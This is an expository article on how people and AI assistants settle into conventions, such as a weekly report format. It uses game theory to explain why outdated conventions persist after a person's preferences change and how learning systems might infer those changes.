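# How people and AI partners adapt to each other: conventions, equilibria and changing preferences

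## What it means for a person and an AI system to adapt to each other

In co-adaptation, a person and an AI system each change their behaviour in response to the other over repeated interaction. Research on it draws on the philosophy of convention, game theory (the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose) and studies of people working with robots and software. Kumar, Chen and Wang (2025) noted in *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* that researchers sometimes use "co-learning" and "co-adaptation" interchangeably, and that the prefix "co" can stand for either "collaborative" or "mutual".

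People adapt to each other all the time. Suppose two colleagues put together a sales summary every Friday. In the first week, one of them asks for last week's figures by region, in a table, with no commentary. By the tenth week, she asks for "the short one" and he sends the right table. Neither of them proposed the phrase as a code. She shortened her request, he guessed correctly, and they kept using it. The same thing can happen with an AI assistant that stores earlier sessions, as her requests get shorter and the assistant's output changes to fit them.

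In the eleventh week she starts wanting commentary after all. This is a preference shift, a change over time in what a person wants, whatever its cause. When she uses the old phrase, the system still produces the old table, and ten weeks of evidence suggest that the table is right.

### Coordination problems and conventions

Most later work on such habits starts from the account the philosopher David Lewis gave in *Convention* (1969). One of his examples is from his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone system used to cut off every local call after three minutes. Both people wanted to resume the call, but if both dialed, each got a busy signal, and if both waited, the call wasn't reconnected. Residents fell into the habit of having the original caller ring back while the other person waited. Having the person called ring back, or the older of the two, would have worked almost as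 well.

Game theorists call this a coordination game, in which the players do best by matching their choices and there is more than one good match. The Oberlin habit is a convention, one of several workable solutions to a recurring coordination problem, and it persists because each side expects the other to keep to it.

In the same example, a policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation, such as "ring back if you placed the call, otherwise wait". A best response is the choice that serves a player best, given what the other player does. If the other person is going to wait, your best response is to call back. When the original caller dials and the other person waits, the pair is at a Nash equilibrium, because neither would gain by changing alone. A reward function assigns a number to each outcome based on how good it is for someone. A resident who cares only about getting the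 line back might assign 1 to a restored call and 0 to a dead line.

For Lewis, a convention is more than a Nash equilibrium. On his first, rough definition, a regularity in a recurring situation is a convention when everyone conforms to it, expects everyone else to conform, and prefers to conform provided that the others do. He also requires at least two solutions in which each player would do strictly worse by changing their action alone. If there were only one good solution, sensible people could usually work it out for themselves and would not need a shared habit.

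The group can be as small as two. Lewis describes a pair who meet every week. At first they make an appointment each time. Later one of them just says "see you here next week", and eventually both turn up without saying anything. They are relying on precedent. Each success gives both people more reason to expect the other to return, and so more reason to return themselves. When a pair has no history, they often choose the option that stands out. Lewis cites experiments by the economist Thomas Schelling in which subjects who could not communicate still coordinated much better than chance.

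Precedent can be ambiguous, though. Suppose I rang you yesterday, the line died, and I rang back. If you ring me today and the line dies again, doing "the same as last time" could mean that I ring back or that you do, as the original caller. People usually manage because they notice the same analogies. An AI system that generalises from a few exchanges faces the same ambiguity, but it may not notice the same analogies as its user. A user who asked for "the short one" might have meant a table, a single page or a version without commentary.

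A convention does not have to be a good one. Lewis uses Rousseau's example of hunters who eat well if they all hunt a stag together and badly if each catches rabbits alone. If they always catch rabbits, Lewis counts that as a convention too. According to the 2024 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), the philosopher Seumas Miller objects that a rabbit hunter does not care what the others hunt. Whether or not it is a convention, the worse habit is stable because no hunter gains by abandoning it alone. To move to a better one, people need to be confident that the others will move too. In Lewis's simplest case, a probability above 50 per cent is enough, but where failing to coordinate does more harm, he puts the threshold above 90 per cent.

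Whether an AI system can be party to a convention depends on how "convention" is defined. Lewis's full definition requires common knowledge (everyone knows the relevant facts, knows that everyone knows them, and so on), and he says that someone who conforms without reason is not a party to the convention. Few people would claim that a chatbot meets these conditions. Later philosophers have required less. Tyler Burge argued that an imagined isolated society whose members believe theirs is the only possible language would still speak it by convention, because the arbitrariness lies in their history and situation and they need not be aware of it. Researchers on human-AI collaboration mostly use a looser notion, in which a convention is an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem. Under that definition, an AI system "expects" something of a person if its behaviour depends on a prediction,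 explicit or built in by training, of what the person will do.

Conventions also differ from norms. A norm is a pattern of behaviour that members of a group expect of one another and may enforce, like sending a thank-you note after a dinner party. Lewis thought that conventions tend to become norms, because someone who breaks one acts against her own preferences and everybody else's, and so invites reproach. Margaret Gilbert replied that people could follow a convention without ever enforcing it. She also pointed out that friends can go on expecting thank-you notes when hardly anyone sends them. Most of what one user and one assistant settle into is convention rather than norm, because nobody will reproach the user for dropping the phrase "the short one".

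### What the task fixes and what the partners choose

Some of what partners learn together would be the same with anyone. Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021) give an example from basketball in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*. Players dribble whoever their teammates are, but raising a hand to mean "pass to me" is specific to particular teammates, who could have picked another signal.

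In their model, the task's reward function determines a list of values *Q*, one for each action the partner could take in a situation *s*, assuming the other player then gives a best response. The partner's convention is a function ρ that takes the situation and these values and returns an action, *a* = ρ(*s*, *Q*). If one action is far better than the rest, every sensible partner takes it and ρ hardly matters, but if two actions tie, the choice depends on ρ. An AI system that plays with many partners can therefore distinguish what the task requires from what is convention. If all the partners do the same thing, the task probably requires it, and if they differ, they are following different conventions. This inference fails when everyone in the sample shares a convention. For example, a system trained only on American drivers would conclude that roads require people to keep right.

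Shih and colleagues then checked whether human pairs carry conventions from one task to the next. They put the partners in each of 23 pairs in separate rooms and had them choose among options at the same time, scoring only if both picked the same good one. Each pair had five tries at three versions of the problem, and partners saw each other's choices after every try. Pairs generally matched on the first try when there was one good option but did worse when there were two. After the researchers changed the task, pairs matched far more often on the first try if they had settled between the same two good options earlier than if the two good options were new.

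That evidence is about people interacting with other people. For the AI half of the paper, Shih and colleagues used simulated partners (hand-written, trained by machine, or built from the recorded choices of the 46 participants) that did not change in response to the AI. The model also takes *Q* from the task, and it is the same for both players. Real users bring their own values, and a person may act differently because either her values or her convention has changed. Someone who sees only her actions cannot tell which.

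### Four changes that look alike from outside

A person's skill and her beliefs about the AI can also change, along with her preferences and conventions. For example, a woman might rewrite half of every draft her AI assistant produces in January, but by April send most of them out without editing them.

| What changed | Why she edits less | How one might find out |
|---|---|---|
| Her preferences | She has come to like the assistant's plain style | Show her unlabelled drafts in both styles and ask her to choose |
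| Her beliefs about the AI | She thinks the drafts are reliable and has stopped checking | Show her evidence of errors and see whether the editing comes back |
| Her skill | She briefs the assistant better, so drafts arrive closer to what she wanted | Give her a different assistant: the skill should carry over |
| The convention | Her short phrases now produce what she always wanted | Give her a different assistant: the phrases should stop working |

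Several of these may happen at once, and the tests distinguish them less clearly in a real office than in theory. The distinction matters because the system should respond differently in each case. If it treats her silence as approval of its style, it is right in the first case and badly wrong in the second.

*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that such changes need not go together. It re-examined four earlier studies of how using AI affects people afterward. In one, medical trainees who had received AI advice repeated the AI's systematic error when working alone, but scored slightly higher on the kind of case the AI had got right. In a second study, trainees' later unaided accuracy depended on how the AI support had been set up, which the original researchers interpreted as knowledge transfer. Herrera-Poyatos and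 colleagues point out that a greater readiness to answer "disease" would explain the accuracy figure equally well, because trainees would then catch more diseased cases without getting any better at telling them from healthy ones.

They also warn against simple before-and-after comparisons. People change with practice and time whether or not they use AI, so they should be compared with what they would have become under some other arrangement. A drop in performance when the AI is taken away does not prove that the AI changed them, because the drop may only reflect the loss of a useful tool.

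### One-way and mutual adaptation

If an assistant learns a user's formatting habits and she carries on as before, only the AI has adapted. Only the user has adapted when she learns which phrasings get good results from a system that stores nothing between sessions. Her phrasings can look like a shared convention when they are a private one. *Convention for One* (O'Connor, 2026) argues, against most of the philosophical tradition, that a single person can have conventions, which coordinate that person's past and future selves. O'Connor's example is a forgetful man who writes "CER" for cereal on his shopping lists. A user who always opens with the same formula may be doing much the same.

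Adaptation is mutual when each side's changes influence the other's. Mutual adaptation is not necessarily beneficial, and the preprint *Socioduality* (2026) lists divergence, stagnation and escalation, along with alignment, as possible outcomes of reciprocal updating.

There is little direct evidence of mutual adaptation. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) reviewed 50 works and sorted them by who adapts. Both sides adapted in 7, only the person in 12, only the AI in 8, and neither in the other 23, because the design allowed a single encounter. Only 11 of the 50 followed the interaction past one episode, and a single episode can hardly show each side responding to the other's changes.

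The figure of 7 in 50 cannot be used as a rate, because Moghaddam and Alipour chose their sample for variety. They began with 124 candidates, kept 69 after reading titles and abstracts and 44 after reading the full texts, and added 6 by following citations. Their stated aim was "coverage of the mechanism space rather than of the literature", and they stopped searching once new works added no new category to their scheme. The sample probably over-represents rare designs, and mutual adaptation may be one of them. But the 50 also include a model for sensing human pose and a benchmark for multimodal AI models, which lower the figure because they gave people and AI systems no opportunity to adapt to each other.

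Some of the seven studies also aren't about one person and one AI system adapting to each other. Moghaddam and Alipour name five in their discussion. One is a conceptual account of how whole populations and AI systems evolve together, and another is about groups whose opinions shift over rounds of statements from an AI mediator. The work of Te'eni and colleagues is closer to the Friday summary. In it, human experts and machine-learning models sorted messages over several cycles, and each side's feedback informed the other's next round.

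Kumar and colleagues found nearly the opposite proportion, with about 84 per cent of their papers describing two-way adaptation. They had searched for terms such as "co-adaptation" and "mutual learning" and required two-way adaptation for inclusion, so the high share is little evidence of how common it is in the wider research. Their list is more useful for showing what kinds of studies exist. It covers publications before January 2024 and consists largely of work on robots. It includes a marble-maze study with 2 participants and a rehabilitation study with 7, as well as a few studies with more than a hundred.

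### What each kind of evidence can establish

Because there is so little direct observation, many conclusions depend on combining weaker sources. Theory shows what follows from stated assumptions, for example that a pair can be stuck with the worse of two conventions. It cannot establish whether people actually give best responses or whether the model's reward function matches what they want.

Laboratory experiments with fixed payoffs help with the confusion in the table above. If a point is worth the same in round fifty as in round one, a player who changes her choices has probably changed her beliefs, her skill or her convention. Researchers can also assign partners at random to test what caused the change. But participants interact with their partners only briefly, and few care much about the points.

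To learn whether preferences themselves change, and how fast, researchers have to ask the same people the same questions months apart. Such longitudinal measurement can show that a preference has changed, but researchers can't attribute the change to an AI system without a comparison group that didn't use the system or used a different one.

Field observation, the study of people as they use deployed systems, offers real stakes and long histories. But it is hard to tell what caused an observed change, because a user's tastes, trust, skill and habits all change over the same months, developers update the system partway through, and people who dislike it stop using it and drop out of the data.

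## How two learners settle on a convention, and what a preference shift does to it

A game with two choices is enough to show what went wrong with the Friday summary. Choice A is the bare table, and choice B is the table with commentary. Each Friday the person lays out her slides for A or B while the AI system prepares A or B, and neither sees the other's choice in time to change. Both receive the person's reward: 3 points if they match on A, 2 if they match on B, and 0 if they don't match. Because they share this reward, they have no conflict of interest, and anything that goes wrong is a failure to coordinate.

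Her best choice depends on what she expects. If *p* is the chance that the AI plays A, then A earns her 3*p* on average and B earns her 2(1 − *p*). A is better when 3*p* > 2(1 − *p*), which means when *p* is above 0.4. For any rewards *a* and *b*, the same steps give the rule that A is best when

*p* > *b*/(*a* + *b*).

The AI faces the same calculation, with *p* now the chance that the person plays A. The threshold is below one half because A has the higher reward, so a player should choose A even when the partner is slightly more likely to play B. But a player who is sure that the partner will play B should play B too. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, one where both play A and one where both play B, and the rewards alone don't determine which one a pair will reach.

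### How early accidents select the convention

In many models, players form the expectation *p* from the record of past play. The economist Peyton Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, showed that a group can learn to coordinate this way with no common knowledge and very little rationality. In his model, called adaptive play, each player treats an incomplete sample of others' recent choices as a forecast and plays the best response to it, without reasoning about what anyone else is thinking.

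Young's players come from a large population and keep meeting different partners. *An Algorithm for Computing Stochastically Stable Distributions with Applications to Multiagent Learning* (2012) contains a two-player version, in which each player remembers the other's last *m* moves and samples *s* of them at random. In the A/B game, let *m* be 4 and *s* be 2. If a player samples two As, her estimate of *p* is 1, and if she samples one A and one B, it is 0.5. Both estimates are above 0.4, so she plays B only when she samples two Bs.

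Suppose the opening rounds went badly, and each player remembers one A, four rounds ago, followed by three Bs. Each has an even chance of recalling the A. With probability one quarter, both miss it and play B. The old A then drops out of both memories, leaving only Bs, so both players will play B forever, earning 2 points a round when they could have earned 3. From the same starting point, they could also both recall the A and play it. A few more draws like that would fill both memories with As, and they would then play A forever.

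In *Nash equilibrium selection by convention*, Bokrantz (2010) describes a convention in this model as an absorbing state, which players never leave once they reach it. When players make no mistakes, early history determines which one they reach. Two users with identical tastes and identical assistants could therefore end up with different habits, and neither habit would be evidence of what its user prefers.

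Incomplete recall helps the players settle on a convention. Suppose that each remembers only the other's last move and always copies it. If the person has just played A and the AI B, then next time she plays B and the AI plays A, and they keep swapping without ever matching. Some randomness in what they recall breaks the cycle. Holdahl and van den Nouweland (2024) proved in *Minimally incomplete sampling and convergence of adaptive play in 2×2 games* that, with two players and two choices, any incomplete sample of the available record is enough for a convention to form. Theorists had long assumed that players had to sample at most half of it.

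### Why the old convention survives a change in preferences

In the eleventh week the person starts wanting commentary. Matching on A is now worth 1 point and matching on B is worth 4, so the threshold for playing A rises to 4/(1 + 4), or 0.8. If after ten weeks she is 90 per cent sure that the AI will play A, then A earns her 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 points on average and B earns her 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, so she plays A. The AI expects the same of her and also plays A, so each confirms the other's expectation. They get 1 point a round when they could get 4 by matching on B. Because she keeps choosing A, the AI can't tell from her choices that her rewards have changed.

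She has made no error, since she knows what she wants, her forecast is accurate and her arithmetic is right. She still has the same reason to expect A, even though her original reason for preferring it is gone.

The more reliable the old habit was, the more likely it is to persist, because she is less likely to test an assistant that has learned her old preference well with a new request. If the pair had coordinated less well and she gave A a probability of only 0.7, she would expect 1.2 from B and 0.7 from A, and would switch at once. At 0.9, she switches unprompted only if B is worth more than nine times as much as A, and at 0.99, only if it is worth more than 99 times as much.

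All this assumes that she predicts the AI's next move from past play. The model that Shih and colleagues use instead assumes that the other player will make the best response to her move. A is then worth 1 and B is worth 4, so a sensible person moves to B immediately. Their assumption fits when the AI sees her move before making its own. When the two choose at the same time, it means she is optimistic that the AI will switch in the same week she does. The carry-over they found in human pairs was for unchanged payoffs, so we can't use it to decide which account is right when the payoffs change.

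The coordination problem remains even when a user and a chatbot take turns, as they usually do, because the AI sees only the user's words and the convention concerns what those words mean. When she types "the short one", she still has to guess how the AI will interpret it.

### Mistakes and announcements

Pairs sometimes leave a bad convention by accident. In Young's full model, players occasionally make mistakes, and enough mistakes close together can change what the partner expects. The table shows how many mistakes this takes when players base their expectations on their partner's last ten moves.

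| | Rewards of 3 and 2 | Rewards of 1 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of As above which A is the better choice | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Bs in the last ten moves needed to end a habit of A | 7 | 3 |
| As in the last ten moves needed to end a habit of B | 5 | 9 |

Before the preference shift, convention A is harder to break than B, so over a very long time a pair that makes occasional mistakes will spend more rounds at A. After the shift, B is much harder to break. Young proved that when mistakes are rare, players typically spend almost all of their time at one equilibrium, which he calls stochastically stable. In games with two players and two choices, this is the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a symmetric game like this one, both players then make the choice that does better against a partner who is equally likely to play either.

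In the A/B game, the risk-dominant equilibrium also has the highest payoff, but that isn't true in general. In Bokrantz's version of the stag hunt, hunting stag has a payoff of 4 if both hunters do it and 0 for a hunter who does it alone, while hunting hare has a payoff of 3 alone and 2 if both do it. Stag is the better choice only if the other hunter will hunt stag with a probability above two thirds, so mistakes favour the equilibrium in which both hunt hare. A user has a similar safe option if she can write out her whole request every time. This is more work than using a shared phrase, but it succeeds whatever the AI has learned.

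Mistakes are also a slow way out of a convention. If an AI that normally plays A slips into B 5 per cent of the time, the chance of three or more Bs in a given run of ten moves is about 1 in 90. At 1 per cent, it is about 1 in 9,000. Making an assistant more consistent is usually an improvement, but it also removes accidents that might have shown a user an alternative. Young (2007) noted in a later survey, *Social Norms*, that shifts driven by chance are rare but quick when they happen, with long periods of no change between them.

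Researchers disagree somewhat about how far the risk-dominance result generalises. Young's survey reports that it holds under a wide range of assumptions about mistakes. Bokrantz describes a variant by Hurkens in which players can recall the same event more than once, so a single mistake may be enough to move the pair from either equilibrium to the other, and neither is favoured in the long run. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* (2025) analyses a learning rule whose long-run outcome doesn't depend on which equilibrium is risk-dominant. An assistant that writes one odd request into its permanent notes and consults them every week may be closer to Hurkens's players than to Young's.

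Instead of waiting for accidents, she can tell the AI that she now wants commentary. The threshold for A is 0.8, so B becomes her better choice once she thinks the AI is more than 20 per cent likely to act on what she said. The AI has good reason to believe her, because they receive the same reward and she therefore has no motive to mislead it.

Announcements fail for more mundane reasons. She may not have noticed that her preferences have changed, or that "the short one" stands for a set of choices she could revoke, since nobody wrote them down. The AI also has to keep acting on what she announced. If it adds commentary this week and goes back to the stored habit next week, her estimate of *p* will soon be back where it was. Young's survey mentions official edicts and role models as "top-down" influences on norms, but the players in its formal model make choices without announcing anything.

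### What it costs to lead the change

Players in Young's models don't try to change the convention. Young (1996) defended this in *Social Coordination and Social Change* by arguing that when very many people interact over a very long time, no individual can expect to have much effect, so it is reasonable for each to respond to things as they are. This defence doesn't work for a pair, because when one partner starts playing B, half of the players have already changed.

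Game theorists model leading as a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player, the leader, chooses knowing that the other, the follower, will give its best response. A leader in the A/B game picks B after the preference shift, because the follower's best response to B is B and matching on B has a payoff of 4. In repeated play, though, the follower doesn't respond straight away, so the leader has to accept mismatches until the follower switches to B.

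Suppose the person switches to B with *T* rounds left, and the AI keeps playing A for *k* rounds before following. She earns nothing for *k* rounds and 4 a round after that, for a total of 4(*T* − *k*). If she had stayed with A, she would have earned *T*. Switching earns her more when 4(*T* − *k*) > *T*, or *T* > 4*k*/3. She therefore needs more than 4 rounds left to gain from switching if the AI takes 3 rounds to follow, and more than 40 if it takes 30.

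Whether to switch also depends on the size of the improvement. Switching from a match worth *a* to one worth *b* is worthwhile when the number of rounds left, *T*, exceeds *kb*/(*b* − *a*). If A were still worth 4 and B only 5, *T* would have to exceed 5*k*, so people will rationally forgo many small improvements.

She may not know how many rounds are left. If the chance of another round is always *d*, and the AI takes *k* rounds to follow her, switching first is worthwhile when *d* to the power *k* is greater than one quarter. If there is a 10 per cent chance that she stops after any round, because she changes jobs or tries a rival product, switching first is worthwhile only if the AI follows within 13 rounds.

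So the AI's adaptation rate, which is how fast it changes its behaviour after new evidence, affects whether the pair ever reaches the better equilibrium. The rate depends on how much history the AI uses and whether it has access to her new rewards. The next table assumes that the pair has played A for 100 rounds before she switches.

| What the AI goes by | Rewards the AI uses | Rounds before it follows (*k*) | Rounds that must remain for switching to pay |
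|---|---|---|---|
| Her last ten moves | New | 3 | 5 |
| Her last ten moves | Old | 7 | 10 |
| Her whole record | New | 26 | 35 |
| Her whole record | Old | 151 | 202 |

In the bottom row, the AI weighs all past evidence equally and still assumes that she prefers A. She would need about four years of Fridays to make leading worthwhile. Yet each part of the AI's policy is reasonable when preferences stay the same, because more data and a well-supported estimate of her rewards both improve its predictions. A system that learns only from the pooled behaviour of many users adapts to her even more slowly. Her switch hardly moves the average, so for her *k* is practically infinite.

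Faster adaptation isn't always better. An AI that switches to B after its partner chooses B once will also switch when that choice was a mistake, and two partners who both react instantly can end up swapping places, as described above. *Inertial Coordination Games* (2024) gives a related result for players who gradually learn about changing conditions rather than about each other. They end up at the risk-dominant choice if they learn slowly enough, but if they learn quickly, a shock can spread and turn into a self-fulfilling spiral.

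The AI could lead instead if it knew that her rewards had changed. The arithmetic is the same, except that *k* is now the number of rounds she takes to follow, and she gets the wrong summary in the meantime. A leader also does better if the other side believes it won't turn back. Rasmusen (2017), in *Incomplete Information in Repeated Coordination Games*, showed that a small chance that one player can make only one move may be enough. That player can pretend to be stuck with the move, and the others will coordinate with him. An AI product that its users can't alter really is stuck with its move. Rasmusen also found that the same uncertainty makes the outcome less efficient in games where each side prefers a different match.

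### Agents that arrive with conventions of their own

So far the person and the AI have started with no conventions. But an AI system may have formed conventions with copies of itself during training. Developers often train game-playing agents by self-play, in which one learning process controls both players and improves them together. Self-play has produced superhuman play in chess, Go and poker, where the aim is to beat the other player. But in a cooperative game, the two copies can agree on any arbitrary code that works, and a new partner won't know it.

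Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrated the difficulty with a game in which two strangers each pick one of ten levers and score 1 point if they pick the same one. If nothing distinguishes the levers, the best they can do is choose at random and match one time in ten. If matching on one of the levers instead scores only 0.9, agents trained by self-play never choose it, because they can score 1 point by agreeing on any of the other nine. Agents from separate training runs usually settle on different levers, so they match only about one time in nine when paired. Two strangers who thought about the problem would both choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can both identify.

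Other-play is a training method that leads agents to the 0.9 lever. The designer first lists the game's symmetries, which are the ways of relabelling its parts that leave the game unchanged, such as swapping two of the 1-point levers. During training, each agent sees the game under its own random relabelling. If an agent has settled on "the third lever", its partner's third lever is usually a different one, so this choice scores almost nothing and training removes it. If *J* is the expected score of a pair of policies π₁ and π₂, self-play maximises *J*(π₁, π₂), while other-play maximises the average of *J*(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all the relabellings φ.

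A and B are not symmetric in the A/B game because swapping them would change the rewards. An other-play agent therefore picks the better match, which is A at first and B after the shift. It has no outdated convention to drop because it has no history. If A and B gave the same reward, an other-play agent could do no better than match half the time, while two partners who had matched once could keep matching every week.

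Hu and colleagues tested other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints about colour or number. The maximum score is 25. They used colour swaps as the symmetries because swapping the colours leaves the game unchanged. They trained 12 agents with each method and then paired agents from different runs. Agents trained with basic self-play scored about 24 with their own training partners and 2.5 with partners from other runs. Other-play raised the score with unfamiliar partners to 15.3 and left the score with training partners almost unchanged. Some agents were also trained to predict which cards were playable, and they scored 17.7 with unfamiliar partners without other-play and 22.1 with it.

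Twenty members of a board-game club each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second. The other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on 2. This is decent evidence about first meetings, though the group was small, and with one game per agent nobody had time to adapt. The self-play agent had averaged about 21 points with agents from training runs that differed only in their random starting point, so doing well with similarly trained agents did not guarantee doing well with people.

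Other-play has several drawbacks. It accepts a lower reward when the best outcomes require an arbitrary choice, as with the 0.9 lever. The designer has to supply the symmetries, which is easy for the colours in a card game but much harder for office work. Other-play also ignores labels, which people often use. Many people asked to pick one of ten identical levers would take the first. And private codes can still form if the relabelling doesn't disturb them. One of the Hanabi agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a code that works just as well after someone swaps the colours.

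Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, also found that several incompatible policies can all be optimal under other-play, and that the method doesn't consistently choose the same one. They proved that adding a tie-breaking rule solves the formal problem, but pointed out that researchers had been trying to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking.

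### No learner can cooperate with every partner

Other-play prepares an agent for a single meeting. An agent that will play many rounds with the same partner might do better to learn that partner's habits during play. In *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) proved that no learning method is guaranteed to succeed at this when the partner is also adapting.

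Alice is the learner and Bob is her partner. Alice knows the payoffs, which lie between 0 and 1, but not Bob's strategy. The game goes on forever, and only her long-run average payoff counts, so early losses don't matter. The benchmark for her average is what she would have earned by playing the best single action from the start. Bob can use any strategy that is "open-ended", which means that if Alice ever commits to one action for good, her average from then on will be the same whatever she did before.

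The last condition makes Bob forgiving. Without it the result would be easy to get. Bob could cooperate as long as Alice had never tried the wrong action and retreat to a safe option forever if she had, and then her first move would be a blind guess with permanent consequences. Loftin and Oliehoek showed that she can still fail when every mistake is reversible. For any number of actions *N* from three upwards, there is a game in which every learning method falls short against some open-ended Bob by at least

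½[(*N* − 2)/*N* − δ]²,

where δ can be as small as one likes. With three actions, the guaranteed shortfall is about 0.06 points a round. With ten it is 0.32, and it approaches one half as *N* grows.

The game in the proof pays 1 for matching and 0 otherwise. Suppose first that Alice explores for a while and then settles on one action. Bob plays at random until she has almost certainly settled. After that, he copies the action she was least likely to settle on whenever she has just played it, and otherwise keeps playing at random. She matches one time in *N* and never finds out that a different action would have earned her a match every time.

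If Alice never stops exploring, a different Bob defeats her. Each time she takes up an action, he works out how long she is likely to keep playing it and plays at random for slightly longer. After that, he would match her in every round until she switched, but by then she nearly always has. She could have earned the full point with any action by sticking to it. For the case where Alice might either stop exploring or continue forever, Loftin and Oliehoek combine the two arguments to show that at least one of the two Bobs lowers her score enough for their result to hold.

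The general bound falls to zero when there are only two actions, so the theorem doesn't cover the A/B game. The argument about endless exploration still applies with two actions, and the exploration makes Alice lose close to half a point a round.

The theorem rules out a guarantee of cooperation, but it doesn't show that cooperation usually fails. In the proof, Bob knows Alice's learning method completely and doesn't have to want a good outcome, which is true of few colleagues. If Alice might either settle or keep exploring, a computer may not even be able to carry out Bob's strategy. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some computable method could succeed with every computable open-ended partner.

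Still, the difficulty arises in everyday cases, because the person who leads a change rarely knows *k*. If she tries B for ten rounds and gives up, she can't tell whether the AI would never have followed or would have followed in the eleventh. Designers of earlier learning methods could offer guarantees because they assumed that a trial period of fixed or slowly growing length was enough to judge any option. Loftin and Oliehoek showed that this assumption fails even for a very ordinary learner. A partner who uses fictitious play, giving the best response to the whole past record, takes longer to switch the longer the old habit has lasted, as in the bottom half of the table of adaptation rates.

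### Levels of reasoning about the partner

Loftin and Oliehoek suggest no longer protecting against every conceivable Bob and instead assuming that he adapts only when he has a reason to. In one version, Bob uses the simplest of the strategies that do best given his beliefs about Alice, so he would play an elaborate waiting game only if he expected to gain by it.

The other version sorts players by their level of reasoning. A level-0 player follows a fixed strategy. A level-1 player adapts, but treats the partner as fixed. A level-2 player takes into account that the partner is adapting too. An AI designer would then assume that people stop at some low level and would build a system to cope with partners up to that level.

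In the A/B game, a level-0 player keeps playing A after the preference shift because she always has. A level-1 player predicts from the record that the AI will probably play A, so she plays A too. A level-2 player reasons that the AI will switch to B if she plays B for *k* rounds, so she does this if enough rounds remain. Two level-1 partners will keep playing A, but a level-1 and a level-2 partner will both reach B if they have enough rounds. Two level-2 partners would both switch to B immediately, but they would match only because B is the one better option. If two new options were equally good, each partner might switch to a different one and wait for the other to follow.

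Loftin and Oliehoek only propose this approach, leaving the design of learning methods with guarantees under these assumptions to future work. Hu and colleagues had already tried training Hanabi agents in levels and found that agents from separate runs still coordinated badly. In hindsight they weren't surprised, because the approach also fails in the lever game. If the level-0 player picks at random, each 1-point lever is worth 0.1 to a level-1 player and the distinctive lever is worth 0.09, so the level-1 player still has to choose arbitrarily among the nine identical levers. Levels help a player anticipate how a partner will adapt, but they don't help it choose between equally good options.

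The proposal also assumes that people hold some belief about how the AI behaves, respond reasonably to it, and stay at least one level below the system designed to cope with them. Even Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026), who train agents in levels of this kind in *NestRL*, accept that people may adapt in other ways. Someone who asks for "the short one" in the eleventh week may be in a hurry and typing what she typed last Friday, without predicting how the AI will respond.

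## Why a changing preference is hard to learn

If an AI system could see the person's rewards directly, it would add the commentary in the eleventh week. But it sees only what she asks for, accepts and edits, so it has to infer what she wants from her behaviour. The usual inference methods assume that what she wants doesn't change.

### From choices to preferences

People don't always choose the option they like best. Most methods therefore use a noisy-choice model, in which a person usually picks the better option but sometimes doesn't. If two options are worth *a* and *b* to her, she picks the first with probability

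1 / (1 + exp(−β(*a* − *b*))).

Here β is her sensitivity to the difference. At 0 she picks at random, and at a high value she nearly always takes the better option. Suppose β is 1 and the AI prepares both summaries, so she can take the one she wants. She takes the table 73 per cent of the time under the old rewards (3 for the table, 2 for the commentary) and 5 per cent of the time under the new ones (1 for the table, 4 for the commentary). Developers use the same formula, known as the Bradley-Terry model, when they train language models on people's judgements of which of two answers is better.

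Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a choice should change the AI's beliefs about rewards. Suppose the AI considers only the old and the new rewards and thinks them equally likely. She then takes the commentary, which has a probability of 0.953 under the new rewards and 0.269 under the old. The odds become 0.953/0.269, or about 3.5 to 1, in favour of the new rewards. Each further choice multiplies the odds by its own ratio of probabilities. Adding the natural logarithms of these ratios, measured in nats, is often easier, and this choice contributes about 1.26 nats.

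*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this kind of inference as a game, now often called an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same world, and both receive the person's reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ that only the person knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as the person acts. The paper proves that the pair can do as well as possible even if the robot keeps track of only the current state of the world and its current belief about θ.

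Because the person and the robot share the reward, the person has a reason to teach. In one example, a paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. If she thought only of her own two items, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that expected her to act this way would learn only that θ is above one half, and would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each, the robot concludes that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.04 points on her own items but gains 3.2 on the robot's. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found a much faster way to solve such games, which also let them relax the assumption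 that the person is rational. They saw the same teaching in larger problems.

θ is "static" in the definition of the game, meaning that the game draws it once, at the start, and it never changes. The robot can therefore validly multiply together the evidence from every round. This stops being valid after a preference shift, because the robot still counts the choices from the first ten weeks in full, even though they are evidence about the old θ.

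Suppose the AI offers both summaries every week. While she prefers the table, her choices add about 1.66 nats of evidence a week on average for the old rewards, and after ten weeks the odds are about 16 million to 1 in their favor. After the shift, her choices add about 1.07 nats a week for the new rewards, so the AI needs about 16 weeks to get back to even odds. If the old preference had lasted 100 weeks, the AI would need about three years.

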